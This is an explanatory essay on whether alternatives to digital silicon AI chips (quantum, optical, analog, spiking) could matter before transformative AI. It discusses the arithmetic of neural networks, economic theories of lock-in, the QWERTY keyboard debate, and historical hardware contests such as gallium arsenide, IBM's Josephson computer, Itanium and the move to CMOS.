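# Hardware Lock-In and AI Timelines: Will Alternatives to Today's AI Chips Matter Before Transformative AI?

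## What does AI run on, and what would count as an alternative?

Nearly all advanced artificial intelligence (AI) runs on digital silicon chips that mainly multiply large tables of numbers. Hardware lock-in is the possibility that the industry has spent so much money on these chips, and built up so much software and skill around them, that it will keep using them even if another kind of computer would have served it better. Researchers and companies are developing several alternatives, including quantum computers, chips that calculate with light, and circuits that imitate the brain. Whether any of these will help AI transform the economy depends on how good they become and whether they are ready before that change happens. Forecasts of when AI will reach a given level of ability or impact are called AI timelines, and they set the deadline for new hardware.

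### The arithmetic inside a model

A neural network, the type of program behind chatbots and image generators, stores what it has learned as numbers, called parameters or weights, in tables called matrices. A language model turns each token (a word or part of a word) into a list of numbers and passes these lists through a stack of layers. Most of the work in a layer is multiplying the lists by the layer's weights. *All About Rooflines*, a chapter of the 2025 online textbook How To Scale Your Model by Google DeepMind engineers, describes a deep learning model as "effectively a bunch of matrix multiplications".

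Take two tokens, each a list of two numbers, and a layer with four weights:

$$\begin{pmatrix}1&2\\3&4\end{pmatrix}\times\begin{pmatrix}5&6\\7&8\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}19&22\\43&50\end{pmatrix}$$

The rows on the left are the tokens, and the middle table holds the weights. Each number in the answer combines one row with one column. The first, for example, is 1×5 + 2×7 = 19. None of the four numbers depends on the others, so four processors could compute them at the same time. Each weight is also used for both tokens. The 5 is used to compute both 19 and 43, so a machine can fetch it from memory once and use it twice.

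Engineers measure this work in floating-point operations (FLOPs), each a single addition or multiplication, and a chip's speed in FLOPs per second (FLOP/s). The appendix to *Efficient Large-Scale Language Model Training on GPU Clusters Using Megatron-LM* (2021) gives the usual rule that multiplying a matrix of m rows and k columns by one of k rows and n columns takes 2mkn operations. The rule counts one addition for every multiplication, so it gives 16 operations for the example above, which needs only 12, but the difference is negligible for matrices thousands of numbers wide.

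The same rule gives the number of operations a whole model needs. Inference, which means running a finished model, takes about two operations per parameter for each token, according to How To Scale Your Model's *All the Transformer Math You Need to Know*. Training, which sets the parameters, takes about six. The extra four come from working backwards through the network after each prediction. For every weight matrix, the training program does one more multiplication to find how the error depends on the weights, and another to find how it depends on the layer's inputs, which it needs to continue to the previous layer. A hypothetical model with 100 billion parameters, trained on 10 trillion tokens, would need about 6×10²⁴ operations. At peak speed, one Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip from 2022, would take about 190 years to do this, and ten thousand of them would take about a week.

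### Why parallel chips suit the work

An ordinary processor is inefficient at this work because it spends most of its energy fetching instructions and moving data, and little on the arithmetic itself. To explain the design of Google's Tensor Processing Unit (TPU), Jouppi (2025), in *Architectures for the AI Era*, notes that adding two 8-bit numbers took only 0.03 picojoules on an older generation of chip. The core of a TPU is a systolic array, a square grid of small units that only multiply and add. The grid holds the weights while the tokens' numbers pass through it. Each unit multiplies its weight by the number passing through, adds the running total from the unit above, and passes the result down. According to Jouppi, a 256-by-256 grid lets the chip reuse each number it fetches more than a hundred times and cuts the energy overhead per operation more than tenfold.

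The trick works because matrix multiplication does a lot of arithmetic on little data. Multiplying two square matrices of side n takes about 2n³ operations but involves only 3n² numbers, counting the answer. That is 16 operations on 12 numbers when n = 2, and two billion operations on three million numbers when n = 1,000. Few algorithms have such a high ratio, and How To Scale Your Model gives this as a large part of the reason researchers use networks dominated by matrix multiplication. Engineers shaped chips for the networks, and researchers favoured networks that the chips could run at scale, so it would be a mistake to treat the dominance of matrix multiplication as a fact about intelligence.

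### The parts of an accelerator

An accelerator is a chip designed to do the arithmetic of AI much faster than a general-purpose processor. The main kind is the graphics processing unit, or GPU, a programmable parallel chip that started out drawing images for video games and now also contains units for multiplying matrices. A custom AI chip, such as Google's TPU or Amazon's Trainium, is a digital accelerator designed only for AI. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* explains that the most expensive component of both kinds is high-bandwidth memory, fast memory that the manufacturer packages with the processor.

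Memory matters because chips can now do arithmetic much faster than they can read data. An H100 can perform about 990 trillion operations per second in a common 16-bit number format, but it can read only 3.35 trillion bytes per second from its memory. It must therefore do roughly 300 operations for every byte it reads, or its arithmetic units sit idle. Training easily meets this requirement because thousands of tokens pass through the same weights together. A chatbot, however, writes one token at a time, and for each token the chip must read every weight it uses and do only two operations with it. Operators compensate by serving a few hundred users' requests at once. Even so, each step takes at least as long as reading the weights. *How to Think About TPUs*, from How To Scale Your Model, calculates that a 200-billion-parameter model spread over 32 TPU v4 chips needs at least 10 milliseconds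 per step to load its weights.

*Performance Modeling and Workload Analysis of Distributed Large Language Model Training* (2024) likewise distinguishes training, which uses nearly square matrices and is limited by arithmetic, from generation, which uses long, thin ones and is limited by memory. Engineers still plan around this distinction. For example, the cost model in *RPEG* (2026), a method for training reasoning models efficiently, counts only matrix multiplication as computation and assumes that nearly all the time spent generating text goes to moving weights and stored context.

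A device that only multiplies matrices faster can speed up AI only so much, because chips also spend time moving data. In *Data Movement Is All You Need*, Ivanov, Dryden and colleagues (2020) timed one layer of BERT, an early language model, during training on Nvidia GPUs. Matrix multiplication made up 99.8% of the operations but only 61% of the time. The other 0.2%, small steps such as rescaling numbers, took 39% of the time because the chip spent it moving data. Even hardware that multiplied matrices instantly would therefore have made the layer only about 2.6 times faster. These shares of time are surely different on today's chips and software, which merge many of the small steps, but the same constraint applies to every proposal to replace the multiplier while leaving the memory where it is.

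Large models also do not fit in one chip's memory. Developers split the matrices across many chips, as How To Scale Your Model's *Sharded Matrices and How to Multiply Them* describes, and the chips exchange partial results over dedicated links. These links are even slower than the chip's memory. A TPU v5p reads its own memory about 25 times faster than it passes data along one axis of its network. Up to 256 H100s can connect so that each reaches any other directly, whereas each TPU connects directly only to its nearest neighbours, which is cheaper and extends to 8,960 chips. An alternative to today's hardware therefore has to replace or work with a whole system of arithmetic, memory and networking.

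### Four levels of lock-in

AI being "locked in" to its hardware can mean being tied to a particular supplier, chip type, physical principle or algorithm. Evidence about one kind of lock-in is of little use in judging the others.

| Level | Present commitment | Example of a switch | Does moving from Nvidia GPUs to Google TPUs break it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supplier | Nvidia | Buying GPUs from its competitor AMD | Yes |
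| Chip type | GPU | Buying a custom AI chip | Yes |
| Physical principle | Digital silicon | Computing with light or analog currents | No |
| Algorithm | Learning through matrix multiplication | Networks that compute by timed pulses | No |

A developer who moves from Nvidia GPUs to TPUs changes supplier and type of chip, but very little else. How To Scale Your Model calculates that a trillion operations take about 1.0 milliseconds on an H100 and 1.1 on a TPU v6e, at peak speed and in the same number format. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes both chips, and most of the memory in AI chips comes from the same three companies. The model is still a stack of matrices and still learns the same way.

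Developers already make this move routinely. Anthropic trains and runs its Claude models on Nvidia GPUs, Google TPUs and Amazon's Trainium, assigning each job to the chip that suits it. According to Martindale (2026), in *Anthropic co-designing custom AI inference chips to bypass costly Nvidia GPUs*, the company is also co-designing its own inference chip, reportedly with Samsung as manufacturer, joining Amazon, Meta, OpenAI and Google in developing custom chips. This is good evidence that lock-in to Nvidia is weaker than it looks, at least for companies of that size. But custom AI chips are still digital silicon, so their adoption is no evidence that quantum or optical computing is any nearer.

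A chip can also change the physical principle without changing the algorithm, or vice versa. An optical chip that multiplies matrices would abandon digital electronics for that step but could, in principle, run existing models. Some brain-inspired chips instead run an unfamiliar algorithm on ordinary digital silicon. Some safety planning also assumes today's algorithm. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), Google DeepMind's plan for making advanced AI safe, covers only large models that learn by gradient descent, the repeated small correction of weights described above. It favours measures that developers could easily add to present training methods, because powerful systems might arrive soon.

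The supplier and the chip type matter a good deal to investors. For the question of alternative hardware, the useful grouping is the incumbent platform, meaning digital silicon accelerators of every make together with their software, factories and supply chain. Against it stand the rival paradigms, hardware that computes on a different physical or logical principle:

- Quantum computers store information in quantum states and use interference between them to solve certain problems in far fewer steps.
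- Optical chips encode numbers in light and multiply them as the light passes through the device.
- Analog chips represent numbers by continuous quantities such as voltage or current, often inside the memory that holds the weights.
- Brain-inspired, or spiking, chips have artificial neurons that communicate by brief pulses and stay idle in between.
- Probabilistic chips use circuits that fluctuate at random to draw samples directly, a task that digital chips must simulate.

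A system that uses light only to carry data does not count as an alternative. Google's larger TPU systems, for example, already join blocks of 64 chips through optical switches, but electronic circuits do the arithmetic.

### The deadline

The term "transformative AI" goes back to Karnofsky (2016), *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, written for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving. Karnofsky defines it briefly as AI that brings on a transition at least comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution. A longer definition lists three kinds of system, any of which would probably qualify: AI that could do all the work of human scientists in developing a technology that drives such a transition; AI that could do, at about the cost of human labour, the jobs that in 2016 made up most full-time employment or over half of world wages;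 or an AI-centred technology, such as surveillance or autonomous weapons, that drives the transition.

The bar for transformative AI is high, because the change it brings must be "comparable to the industrial revolution." In Muehlhauser's *What Open Philanthropy Means by "Transformative AI"*, six historical measures of human well-being and empowerment show that the industrial revolution had a far larger effect than the Black Death or either world war. Muehlhauser adds that people who speak of a "fourth industrial revolution" usually mean something much smaller. The definition is also vague. *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) argues that it is far from obvious what a comparable change would consist of. Forethought's *Broad Timelines* offers some rough markers, such as AI that has made half of all people permanently unemployable or has doubled the global rate of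 technological progress, and accepts that even afterwards nobody may be able to say in which year transformative AI arrived.

A more important ambiguity for hardware is whether AI counts as transformative once it has certain abilities or only once it has changed the world. Karnofsky's longer definition depends largely on what AI systems could do, and his shorter one on what happens to the world. The two dates may be far apart. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) points out that a person can consistently expect very capable AI soon and its spread through the economy much later. Transformative AI is best defined here by its impact, as AI whose effect on the world is comparable to that of the industrial revolution. This definition gives rival hardware a better chance of mattering, because it allows extra years for building factories, and capable AI might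 help design the new machines during those years.

The question is then testable. Before transformative AI arrives, will a rival paradigm either supply a meaningful share of the world's AI computing or provide an important capability that digital silicon would have lacked?

An alternative could reasonably be called meaningful if it did a tenth of a year's AI training and inference, regardless of how many prototypes were built or chips sold. Epoch AI finds that the AI computing capacity added each quarter has doubled about every nine months since 2024. If total capacity grows at that pace, even a tenth of it would be a modest contribution, equal to about six weeks of growth. An alternative with a smaller share would hardly change when transformative AI arrives, unless it could do something the rest of the hardware could not.

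That exception is why the question has a second half. A quantum computer does not work through long lists of multiplications, so its output can't be sensibly converted into H100-equivalents, the unit analysts use to add up AI capacity. It could still count if, for example, it simulated materials that no digital computer could simulate and AI progress turned out to depend on the results. The comparison has to be with what digital chips would have achieved by the same date, since they also keep improving.

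## How does a technology become locked in?

Lock-in usually starts with increasing returns: a technology becomes more valuable, or cheaper, as more people adopt it. An early lead then attracts new adopters, who lengthen the lead, until switching to a rival costs more than it is worth. Economists call the wider phenomenon path dependence, because the present outcome depends on earlier events, including small or accidental ones. The best-known formal model of it is by the economist W. Brian Arthur. The typewriter keyboard is the best-known example, although it is disputed.

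### Arthur's model of two technologies

In *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events*, Arthur (1989) considers two new technologies, A and B, that compete to replace an old one. Adopters arrive one at a time, in random order, as their old equipment wears out. Each must choose immediately and cannot switch later. When A and B have equal numbers of users, half the adopters (A-types) prefer A and the other half (B-types) prefer B. Each adopter considers only the current value of A and B. Nobody owns either technology, so no company can cut its price to win early customers.

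Suppose an A-type values A at 10 plus the number of people already using it, and B at 8 plus the number using B. A B-type has the opposite tastes, valuing B at 10 plus its users and A at 8 plus its users. If A has $n_A$ users and B has $n_B$, a B-type will choose A when

$$8+n_A>10+n_B,\quad\text{which means}\quad n_A-n_B>2.$$

As long as neither technology leads by more than two users, everyone follows their own taste (assuming they still do so when the lead makes the two equally good for them). Once A leads by three, B-types choose it too. Every new arrival then adds to A's lead, and B never gets another user. The reverse happens if B gets three ahead. Until then, each arrival is equally likely to move the lead by one in either direction. One technology is certain to get three ahead eventually, and on average this takes only nine arrivals.

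The order of arrivals can therefore decide the winner. Suppose there are six adopters, three of each type. If the A-types come first, A leads by three, so the B-types also choose A and it gets all six users. If the B-types come first, B gets all six. If the two types alternate, each technology gets three users and neither is locked in. The people and their tastes are the same in all three cases. In *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events*, an earlier version of the model, Arthur (1983) calls whatever fixes the order "historical small events", meaning events too minor for an observer to know in advance.

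In this example, A's chance of winning when it leads by $x$ users is $(x+3)/6$. It starts at one half, rises to two thirds if the first arrival is an A-type, and reaches five sixths if the second is too. Merit also affects the odds. If A-types valued B at only 5 plus its users, B would need a lead of six to win them over, and A's chance at the start would be two thirds, so it would still lose one time in three.

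Lock-in does not happen when returns diminish. Hydroelectric power, for example, gets more expensive as it spreads, because builders use the best dam sites first. Adopters then move towards whichever technology is less used, and in Arthur's model the market ends up split about evenly, regardless of which adopters came first.

The two technologies in the example are mirror images, so neither outcome is a mistake. Arthur's 1989 article also includes a case in which one outcome is a mistake. The first adopter gets 10 from A and only 4 from B, but B improves faster and is the better technology once more than thirty people have adopted it. Each adopter in turn chooses A because it is the better choice for them at the time, and a large market ends up with the worse technology.

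A small subsidy cannot undo lock-in. When A has 100 users and B has none, a B-type gets 108 from A and 10 from B. Only a subsidy of more than 98 would make the B-type choose B, and that amount grows with each new user of A. Arthur adds that a subsidy large enough to revive the losing technology may drive out the winning one instead.

Two of the model's assumptions matter for AI chips. One is that returns keep rising. Arthur points out that if they level off, both technologies can survive, and this may partly explain why GPUs and custom AI chips now coexist. The other assumption is that both technologies are new. Arthur thinks that in the most common case, people adopt a technology for good reasons, and users and machinery have adjusted to it by the time conditions change. His examples include the programming language FORTRAN and the narrow gauge of British railways. A rival paradigm to digital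 silicon faces a similarly established technology.

### Where increasing returns come from

Increasing returns have at least five sources, and all of them apply to AI chips.

| Source | Why adoption adds value | Example from AI chips |
|---|---|---|
| Learning by doing | Makers and users improve a technology through practice. | Each generation of accelerators teaches designers and manufacturers how to make the next one with fewer defects. |
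| Scale | Producers spread fixed costs over more units. | Designing an advanced chip costs about the same whether the company sells a thousand or a million. |
| Networks of users | Users benefit from others who have made the same choice. | Engineers who use CUDA, Nvidia's programming platform for its GPUs, can reuse one another's code. |
| Complementary products | Other companies make things that work with the technology. | Suppliers design servers, memory and software libraries around the leading chips. |
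| Shared expectations | People choose what they expect others to choose. | Developers hesitate to write software for a chip whose maker may not exist in three years. |

Complementary products can affect research as well as sales. In *Should attention be all we need?*, Fishman and Hancox-Li (2022) note that spiking (pulse-based) neural networks never gained much of a following in machine learning, which they attribute largely to how hard these networks are to run on standard hardware. This may be an example of what the computer scientist Sara Hooker calls the hardware lottery, where an idea wins because it suits the available machines.

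Increasing returns, however, explain only some of the fall in the price of computing. Margolis and a fellow economist, Stan Liebowitz, argue that the costs of many new technologies fall more because of rapid technical progress than because of scale. A rival kind of chip made in the same factories would benefit from part of that progress. Returns on AI chips can also diminish. If demand for them pushes up the price of memory or electricity, any alternative that needs less of either becomes more attractive.

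### The typewriter keyboard

*Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (David, 1985) made the keyboard the standard example of lock-in. Christopher Sholes built a typewriter with its keys in alphabetical order, then rearranged them by trial and error because the metal bars that carried the letters kept jamming. Remington took over manufacturing in 1873 and completed the layout, now called QWERTY after its first six letters. At the start of the 1880s, there were only about 5,000 QWERTY machines in the United States. Rival companies soon sold typewriters without such bars, some with a row of ten letters that can spell over 70% of English words. Yet between 1895 and 1905, the main makers of these bar-free typewriters began to offer QWERTY as well.

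David explains this by the spread of touch typing, which typists first developed on Remington's keyboard in the late 1880s. A typewriter became much more valuable to an office that could hire someone who knew its layout (David calls this technical interrelatedness). Every additional QWERTY typist made QWERTY machines a better purchase, and every additional machine made the layout more worth learning, which gave the whole system economies of scale. Typists could not easily unlearn a layout, so their investment in it was close to irreversible. But manufacturers could rearrange keys at little cost, so they adapted the machines to the typists. By the same logic, the maker of a new AI chip has a strong incentive to make it run existing models, however well it might run other models.

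Nothing in the story so far implies that the industry made a mistake, but David also claimed that it had settled on "the wrong system". His evidence was a keyboard that August Dvorak, a professor at the University of Washington, patented in the 1930s. According to David, US Navy experiments in the 1940s showed that typists were enough faster on the Dvorak keyboard to repay the cost of retraining them within ten days of full-time work.

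Liebowitz and Margolis (1990), in *The Fable of the Keys*, replied that there was virtually no evidence that QWERTY was inferior. Their shorter magazine version, *Typing Errors* (Reason, 1996), describes how they eventually found a copy of the Navy report. The Navy had retrained 14 typists on Dvorak machines, and after 83 hours their average speed had risen from 32 to 56 words a minute, a gain of 75%. Another 18 typists who trained further on QWERTY gained only 28%. The two figures are not comparable, because the report calculated the Dvorak gain from the first and last test scores but the QWERTY gain from averages of the first four tests and the last four. The averaging at the start alone cut the measured QWERTY gain by almost half. Dvorak, who owned the patent on his keyboard, was the Navy's leading expert on such studies and reportedly ran the experiment himself.

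A better test came in the mid-1950s, when the US General Services Administration commissioned Earle Strong of Pennsylvania State University to check the earlier results. Ten typists who switched to a Dvorak keyboard needed well over 25 days, at four hours a day, to regain their old QWERTY speed. They then continued training on Dvorak while ten typists of matching skill trained on QWERTY, and the QWERTY group improved faster. Strong advised the government to spend its money on more QWERTY training.

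Strong's experiment had only ten typists in each group, so it cannot rule out a small advantage for Dvorak. Liebowitz and Margolis themselves cite a 1973 study at Western Electric in which six typists were 2.6% faster after 104 hours of Dvorak training. Even if the keyboard caused the whole gain, each typist would have needed about 4,000 hours of typing, or two years of full-time work, to make up the training time. An employer might reasonably have declined to pay for the training, especially since the typist could leave. David's claim that retraining would recover its cost in ten days looks badly wrong, and without it there is little left of the case that QWERTY was an expensive mistake.

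### Three degrees of path dependence

Part of the quarrel was about what lock-in means. Five years after their first reply, Liebowitz and Margolis, in *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History*, distinguished three claims that economists tended to run together:

- In first-degree path dependence, an early choice has lasting effects but does no harm. A country that drives on the left is committed to the left, and is no worse off for it.
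- In second-degree path dependence, people come to regret the choice, but nobody could have known better when they made it.
- In third-degree path dependence, the mistake was avoidable. Someone knew, or could have found out, that another option was better, and there was a feasible way to reach it, yet the market did not do so.

Lock-in is a market failure only if the mistake was avoidable. Establishing this requires showing that a better technology existed, and that somebody could have recognised it as better and brought about the switch for less than it was worth, counting the cost of retraining people, replacing equipment and getting everyone to move together. QWERTY would easily have met this test if retraining typists on Dvorak had paid for itself in ten days. Without that payback, it is at most a second-degree case.

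Liebowitz and Margolis apply the same test to Arthur's example, in which technology B starts out worse than A but improves faster. If adopters know that B will be better for a large market, and expect a large market, they can all choose B from the start. If nobody knows, choosing A is bad luck rather than a failure. The mistake is avoidable only if someone knows that B will be better but cannot profit from knowing it. That condition is hard to meet if B has an owner, because the owner can pay early adopters to join and recover the money from later ones. Arthur's model rules this out only by assuming that technologies have no owners.

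This is a serious objection to any simple account of lock-in in AI chips. Companies own their designs, and a start-up with a better chip can sell it below cost for years if investors believe in it. But investors may not be convinced, because nobody knows what an immature technology could become. Liebowitz and Margolis discuss a 1991 model by Robin Cowan that covers this case. Each trial of a technology both improves it and reduces the uncertainty about its merits, so adopters may settle on the familiar option without trying the better one enough to learn that it is better. Liebowitz and Margolis accept that this would count as third-degree path dependence, since a planner who valued the experiments for their own sake could avoid it. For hardware as unproven as quantum or optical computing, this kind of lock-in seems to me more worrying than the kind in the keyboard example.

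### What later evidence adds

Economists have since tried to produce lock-in in the laboratory. Jane Takes On History's *Battle of the Keys* (2021) reports on a 2009 study in which Tanjim Hossain and John Morgan looked for groups that stayed with an inferior product and found none. They concluded that the danger existed mainly "in the minds of theorists". The result is good evidence that people can coordinate on a better option when they can see it, but weaker evidence about industries, because a laboratory market has no factories to write off and no skills that took years to learn.

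David (1999), in *At last, a remedy for chronic QWERTY-skepticism!*, defended the theory against doubts about its most famous example, the QWERTY keyboard. His 1985 article had already described the keyboard story as illustrative and left open how much of the economy works this way. Andreas Reinstaller and Werner Hölzl sided with David in 2009, but Langlois (2009), in *QWERTY in the Long Run*, objected that they had misread Liebowitz and Margolis, whose question was whether anyone could have remedied the outcome beforehand.

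*Hidden in Plain Sight* (Galbraith and Kay, 2025) argues that QWERTY was a deliberate and nearly optimal solution to the problem of jamming typebars. Bars jammed when a typist struck two neighbouring ones in quick succession, and Sholes's layout gave neighbouring bars to letters that rarely occur together in English. In the 145,000 words of Mark Twain's *Life on the Mississippi*, letters on neighbouring bars occur together 146 times with QWERTY. With Dvorak's layout on the same machine, they would do so 2,358 times, about 16 times as often.

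These counts make it hard to keep calling QWERTY an accident, but they do not rule out path dependence and could even support it. By Galbraith and Kay's own account, typewriters with a different mechanism became dominant after 1900, so the layout stayed in use after the problem it solved was gone. They suggest that it lasted for other reasons. Still, this fits what Arthur described as the most common form of lock-in, in which a sound choice persists after its original purpose has gone.

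Video recorders are a clearer case of a lead that did not last. Sony introduced its Betamax in 1975 and had the American market almost to itself for nearly two years. In the summer of 1977 the electronics company RCA began selling machines that used the rival VHS format and recorded for four hours, against Betamax's two. According to Liebowitz and Margolis, VHS was outselling Betamax within months. Sony's lead gave it little protection because buyers cared about recording time and most households had not yet bought either machine.

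### What it takes to break lock-in

According to the online notebook *QWERTY, Lock-In and Path Dependence*, the condition for switching to a new technology is that the present value of the gain exceeds the cost of switching. Money already spent matters only insofar as it makes the old equipment cheaper to keep running than the new equipment is to buy.

In Arthur's model, if A has 100 users, a newcomer with none must be worth more than 110 to win over an A-type, although A itself was worth only 10 at the start. But if the benefit of having more users stops growing after the first 20, the newcomer needs to be worth only a little over 30, even when A has millions of users. The strength of lock-in therefore depends on how much the next adopter still adds, so market share alone is a poor measure of it.

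Lock-in also depends on whether adopters can move together. Suppose A is worth 110 to each of its 100 users, and a newcomer is worth 15 plus the number of other people using it. If all 100 switched at once, each would be better off, but anyone who switched alone would give up 110 for 15. Thousands of separate offices and typists could not easily coordinate a switch. But a few very large companies buy much of the world's AI hardware, and Google designs chips, writes their software and trains its own models on them. A company in that position can move a whole system at once and keep the gains, so an avoidable failure to coordinate is less likely than it was with typewriters.

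The best technology can become locked in too, so the theory does not imply that digital silicon is inferior to its rivals. It also does not imply that silicon will stay dominant. Calling a rival paradigm a missed opportunity in the third-degree sense would require evidence that it could do the work better, by enough to cover the cost of switching, and that the industry had passed it over anyway. Arthur's model also does not predict when a change would happen. In the model, lock-in lasts forever because returns never stop rising. In practice, returns can level off within a few years or keep rising for decades, and that difference is crucial for AI timelines.

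## What happened when earlier computing hardware was challenged?

Past hardware contests give some idea of how long lock-in lasts and what ends it. Gallium arsenide failed to displace silicon, IBM's superconducting computer never reached the market, and Intel's Itanium processor lost to the older x86 design. But incumbents have also lost. IBM's mainframes switched to a cheaper kind of transistor, ordinary microprocessors replaced specialised supercomputers, and GPUs took over neural network research from general-purpose processors (CPUs).

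One calculation is useful for comparing these cases. Suppose a rival is $k$ times as fast as the incumbent and stays at that speed, while the incumbent doubles in speed every $T$ years. The incumbent then catches up after

$$t=T\log_2 k\ \text{years.}$$

For decades, manufacturers doubled the number of transistors on a silicon chip about every two years, a trend known as Moore's law. If speed rose at the same pace, a threefold speed lead would last about three years and a fivefold lead less than five. A rival that took ten years to develop would have to be 32 times as fast as the incumbent was when development began to match it at launch.

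### Gallium arsenide against silicon

Gallium arsenide is a semiconductor in which electrons travel about five times faster than in silicon. It also resists radiation, which interested the US military. Carver Mead built the first gallium arsenide field-effect transistor at the California Institute of Technology in 1965. Scientists began promoting the material for faster chips in the early 1970s, according to Whitesides in *Gallium Arsenide*. In 1977 DARPA, the US military's research agency, began a project, initially costing $5.47 million, at the aerospace company Rockwell to make a chip with more than 1,000 logic gates (small circuits that perform operations such as AND). Rockwell succeeded in September 1980, according to *DARPA Technical Accomplishments* (Van Atta, Reed and Deitchman, 1991).

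By then 15 years had passed since Mead's transistor, and gallium arsenide was still hard to work with. Its crystals had defects and impurities, and it does not grow a useful insulating oxide on its surface as silicon does. DARPA next wanted a complete signal processor for use in space. This required increasing both the complexity of the chips and the yield, the share of chips that work, by orders of magnitude at the same time. Silicon developers had gone through the same learning process, but gallium arsenide developers had to do it faster, while silicon kept improving. By 1990, the silicon chips in leading mainframes held 10,000 to 20,000 gates each, according to the Semiconductor History Museum of Japan's *Shift of mainframe CPUs to CMOS*.

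Seymour Cray, the best-known designer of supercomputers, chose gallium arsenide chips for the Cray-3, which he intended to be ten times as fast as the Cray-2, according to the Computer History Museum's *Smaller and Faster*. His company, Cray Computer, made the chips in its own factory. A Cray-3 at the National Center for Atmospheric Research (NCAR) ran at 480 MHz, the fastest clock speed of any supercomputer then available, according to NCAR's *CCC Cray-3*. But the company closed in 1995, having sold one partially completed machine according to the museum, or none according to a Microprocessor Report editorial from that year.

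Gallium arsenide did succeed in radio equipment. From 1986 the US government invested about half a billion dollars in microwave chips, most of them gallium arsenide, according to Microwaves & RF's *Searching For That Semi Combination*. DARPA's *MIMIC* lists military radar among the first uses and says mobile phone designers adopted the chips once yields rose and costs fell. These chips handle high-frequency signals and need far fewer transistors than a computer processor, so poor yield is much less of a problem.

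### IBM's superconducting computer

A Josephson junction consists of two superconductors, materials that carry current without resistance when very cold, with an extremely thin insulator between them. It can switch in much less than a billionth of a second and uses very little power. IBM researcher Juri Matisoo reported a working switch of this kind in 1966, and IBM spent the next 17 years trying to build a computer from such switches. *Between research and development* (Mody, 2016) reports that the programme had about 125 staff at its peak in the early 1980s and cost about $20 million a year. The National Security Agency, which wanted faster machines for breaking Soviet codes, paid about a quarter of the cost.

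In 1980 IBM asked Emerson Pugh, a physicist and manager, to compare Josephson technology with silicon over the following 15 years. Pugh's committee estimated that a Josephson chip might someday be three to six times as fast as a silicon chip that used the same power. A physicist who reviewed the result put the advantage at no more than three. The committee also found that engineers had shrunk silicon circuits much further without overheating them than anyone had hoped when the programme began. According to *The History of the Mainframe*, IBM's largest mainframe went from 5 million instructions per second in 1980 to 24 million in 1982, partly because IBM put more processors in each machine. At the end of 1980, 12 of the 15 members of a task force voted to cancel the Josephson programme, but IBM instead appointed a new director and gave him two years.

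IBM's engineers solved some of the hardest problems. *Superconductivity at IBM* (Gallagher, Harris and Ketchen, 2012) describes a multi-chip test system that ran with a 3.7-nanosecond cycle, close to its target. A development line in East Fishkill, New York, made junctions precisely enough for computer chips, which critics had long said was impossible. But IBM never managed to design a reliable fast memory chip, and the 3.7-nanosecond test used a length of transmission line instead. Gates also sometimes failed to reset at the end of a cycle, more often at higher speeds.

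By 1983 IBM expected a Josephson computer to be only about three times as fast as a silicon one at launch, and expected that lead to shrink afterwards. It ended the programme on 23 September that year. Mody puts the total cost at roughly a quarter of a billion dollars in 2016 prices. Laboratories in Japan continued, and in 1988 Fujitsu demonstrated a 4-kilobit Josephson memory. By then, IBM had a 5-kilobit silicon memory that responded in under a nanosecond at room temperature.

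Silicon's progress was probably not the only reason the Josephson programme failed. Veterans of the programme still disagree about whether the decisive factor was silicon's progress, the lack of a fast memory or the resetting problem. Without a fast memory, a Josephson computer would have been of little use even if silicon had not improved.

### Itanium against x86

Itanium was a more conventional rival. Intel and Hewlett-Packard (HP) developed it as a successor to x86, the instruction set (the list of basic commands a processor understands) of nearly all personal computers. It was an ordinary silicon chip that Intel could make in its own factories. Its novelty was that the compiler, the software that translates a program into instructions, decided beforehand which instructions to run at the same time. An x86 chip makes this decision while the program runs.

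Itanium sales fell far short of forecasts. In 1997, the market research company IDC forecast that they would reach $38 billion in 2001, according to *Itanium (IA-64), an Obituary*. In 2000, IDC forecast $28 billion for 2004. Actual sales in 2004 were $1.5 billion, from 33,623 servers, according to Computable's *Verkoop Itanium-servers ver beneden peil* (2005).

Itanium failed despite heavy investment and industry support. Its makers spent billions of dollars on it over more than ten years, according to InternetNews' *Itanium on the Grow?*. Compaq, Dell and IBM all announced machines, and Compaq gave up its own Alpha processors in favour of Itanium. Arthur's theory predicts that such expectations of success can be self-fulfilling, but Itanium did not displace x86, although it helped to eliminate Alpha and another rival, MIPS.

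Itanium failed partly because compilers could not schedule instructions as well as x86 chips did at run time, according to bad.technology's *Intel Itanium Architecture Abandoned After 18-Year Failure to Replace x86*. The larger problem was that x86 could gain Itanium's main attractions without requiring users to replace their software. AMD extended x86 to 64 bits in 2003, which let programs use much more memory, and Intel soon did the same. Intel had hoped that a single chip family would run everything. The analyst Jonathan Eunice, quoted in techitcom's *Itanium a cautionary tale*, said this promise had "largely been achieved, but with x86." Intel shipped the last Itanium chips in 2021, 20 years after the first.

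### IBM's move from bipolar to CMOS chips

The silicon chips that beat the Josephson junction did not last much longer. They used bipolar transistors, which switch quickly but consume a lot of power. In 1990 the three leading mainframe makers, IBM, Fujitsu and Hitachi, still relied on water-cooled bipolar chips. The alternative was CMOS, also made of silicon, which pairs transistors of opposite types so that a circuit draws very little power except while switching. Engineers at Fairchild demonstrated it in 1963. It first proved useful in products that needed low power, such as digital watches, and by the 1980s it was the standard technology for microprocessors.

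Guadagno and colleagues, retired IBM engineers, recall that in the early 1990s CMOS chips doubled in performance every 18 months, while bipolar chips took about four years. IBM also could not afford the factory needed for the next generation of bipolar chips. Cheaper machines were already an obvious threat. A typical IBM 9121 mainframe cost $1.5 million and was about twice as fast as a $10,000 computer with an Intel 80486 chip, according to *Teardown of a logic chip from a vintage IBM ES/9000 mainframe* (2021). The mainframe therefore cost about 75 times as much for the same processing speed, although this comparison ignores its much better memory access and input/output.

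IBM switched its mainframes from bipolar chips to CMOS while CMOS was still far slower. Its largest bipolar mainframe in 1993 delivered 405 MIPS, and the CMOS machine that followed in 1994 delivered 66. At the engineers' two rates of improvement, closing that sixfold gap should have taken a little over six years. IBM closed it in about two, reaching 413 MIPS in 1996, and its 1998 model delivered 1,148. Nextgov's *IBM rolls out new CMOS products* (1997) reported that IBM announced the end of bipolar development in June 1997, saying that its new CMOS system matched the computing power of its last bipolar one at a much lower cost. The CMOS machine used 30 chips and 5 kilovolt-amperes of electricity, compared with 5,960 chips and 144 kilovolt-amperes for a bipolar machine of about the same computing power.

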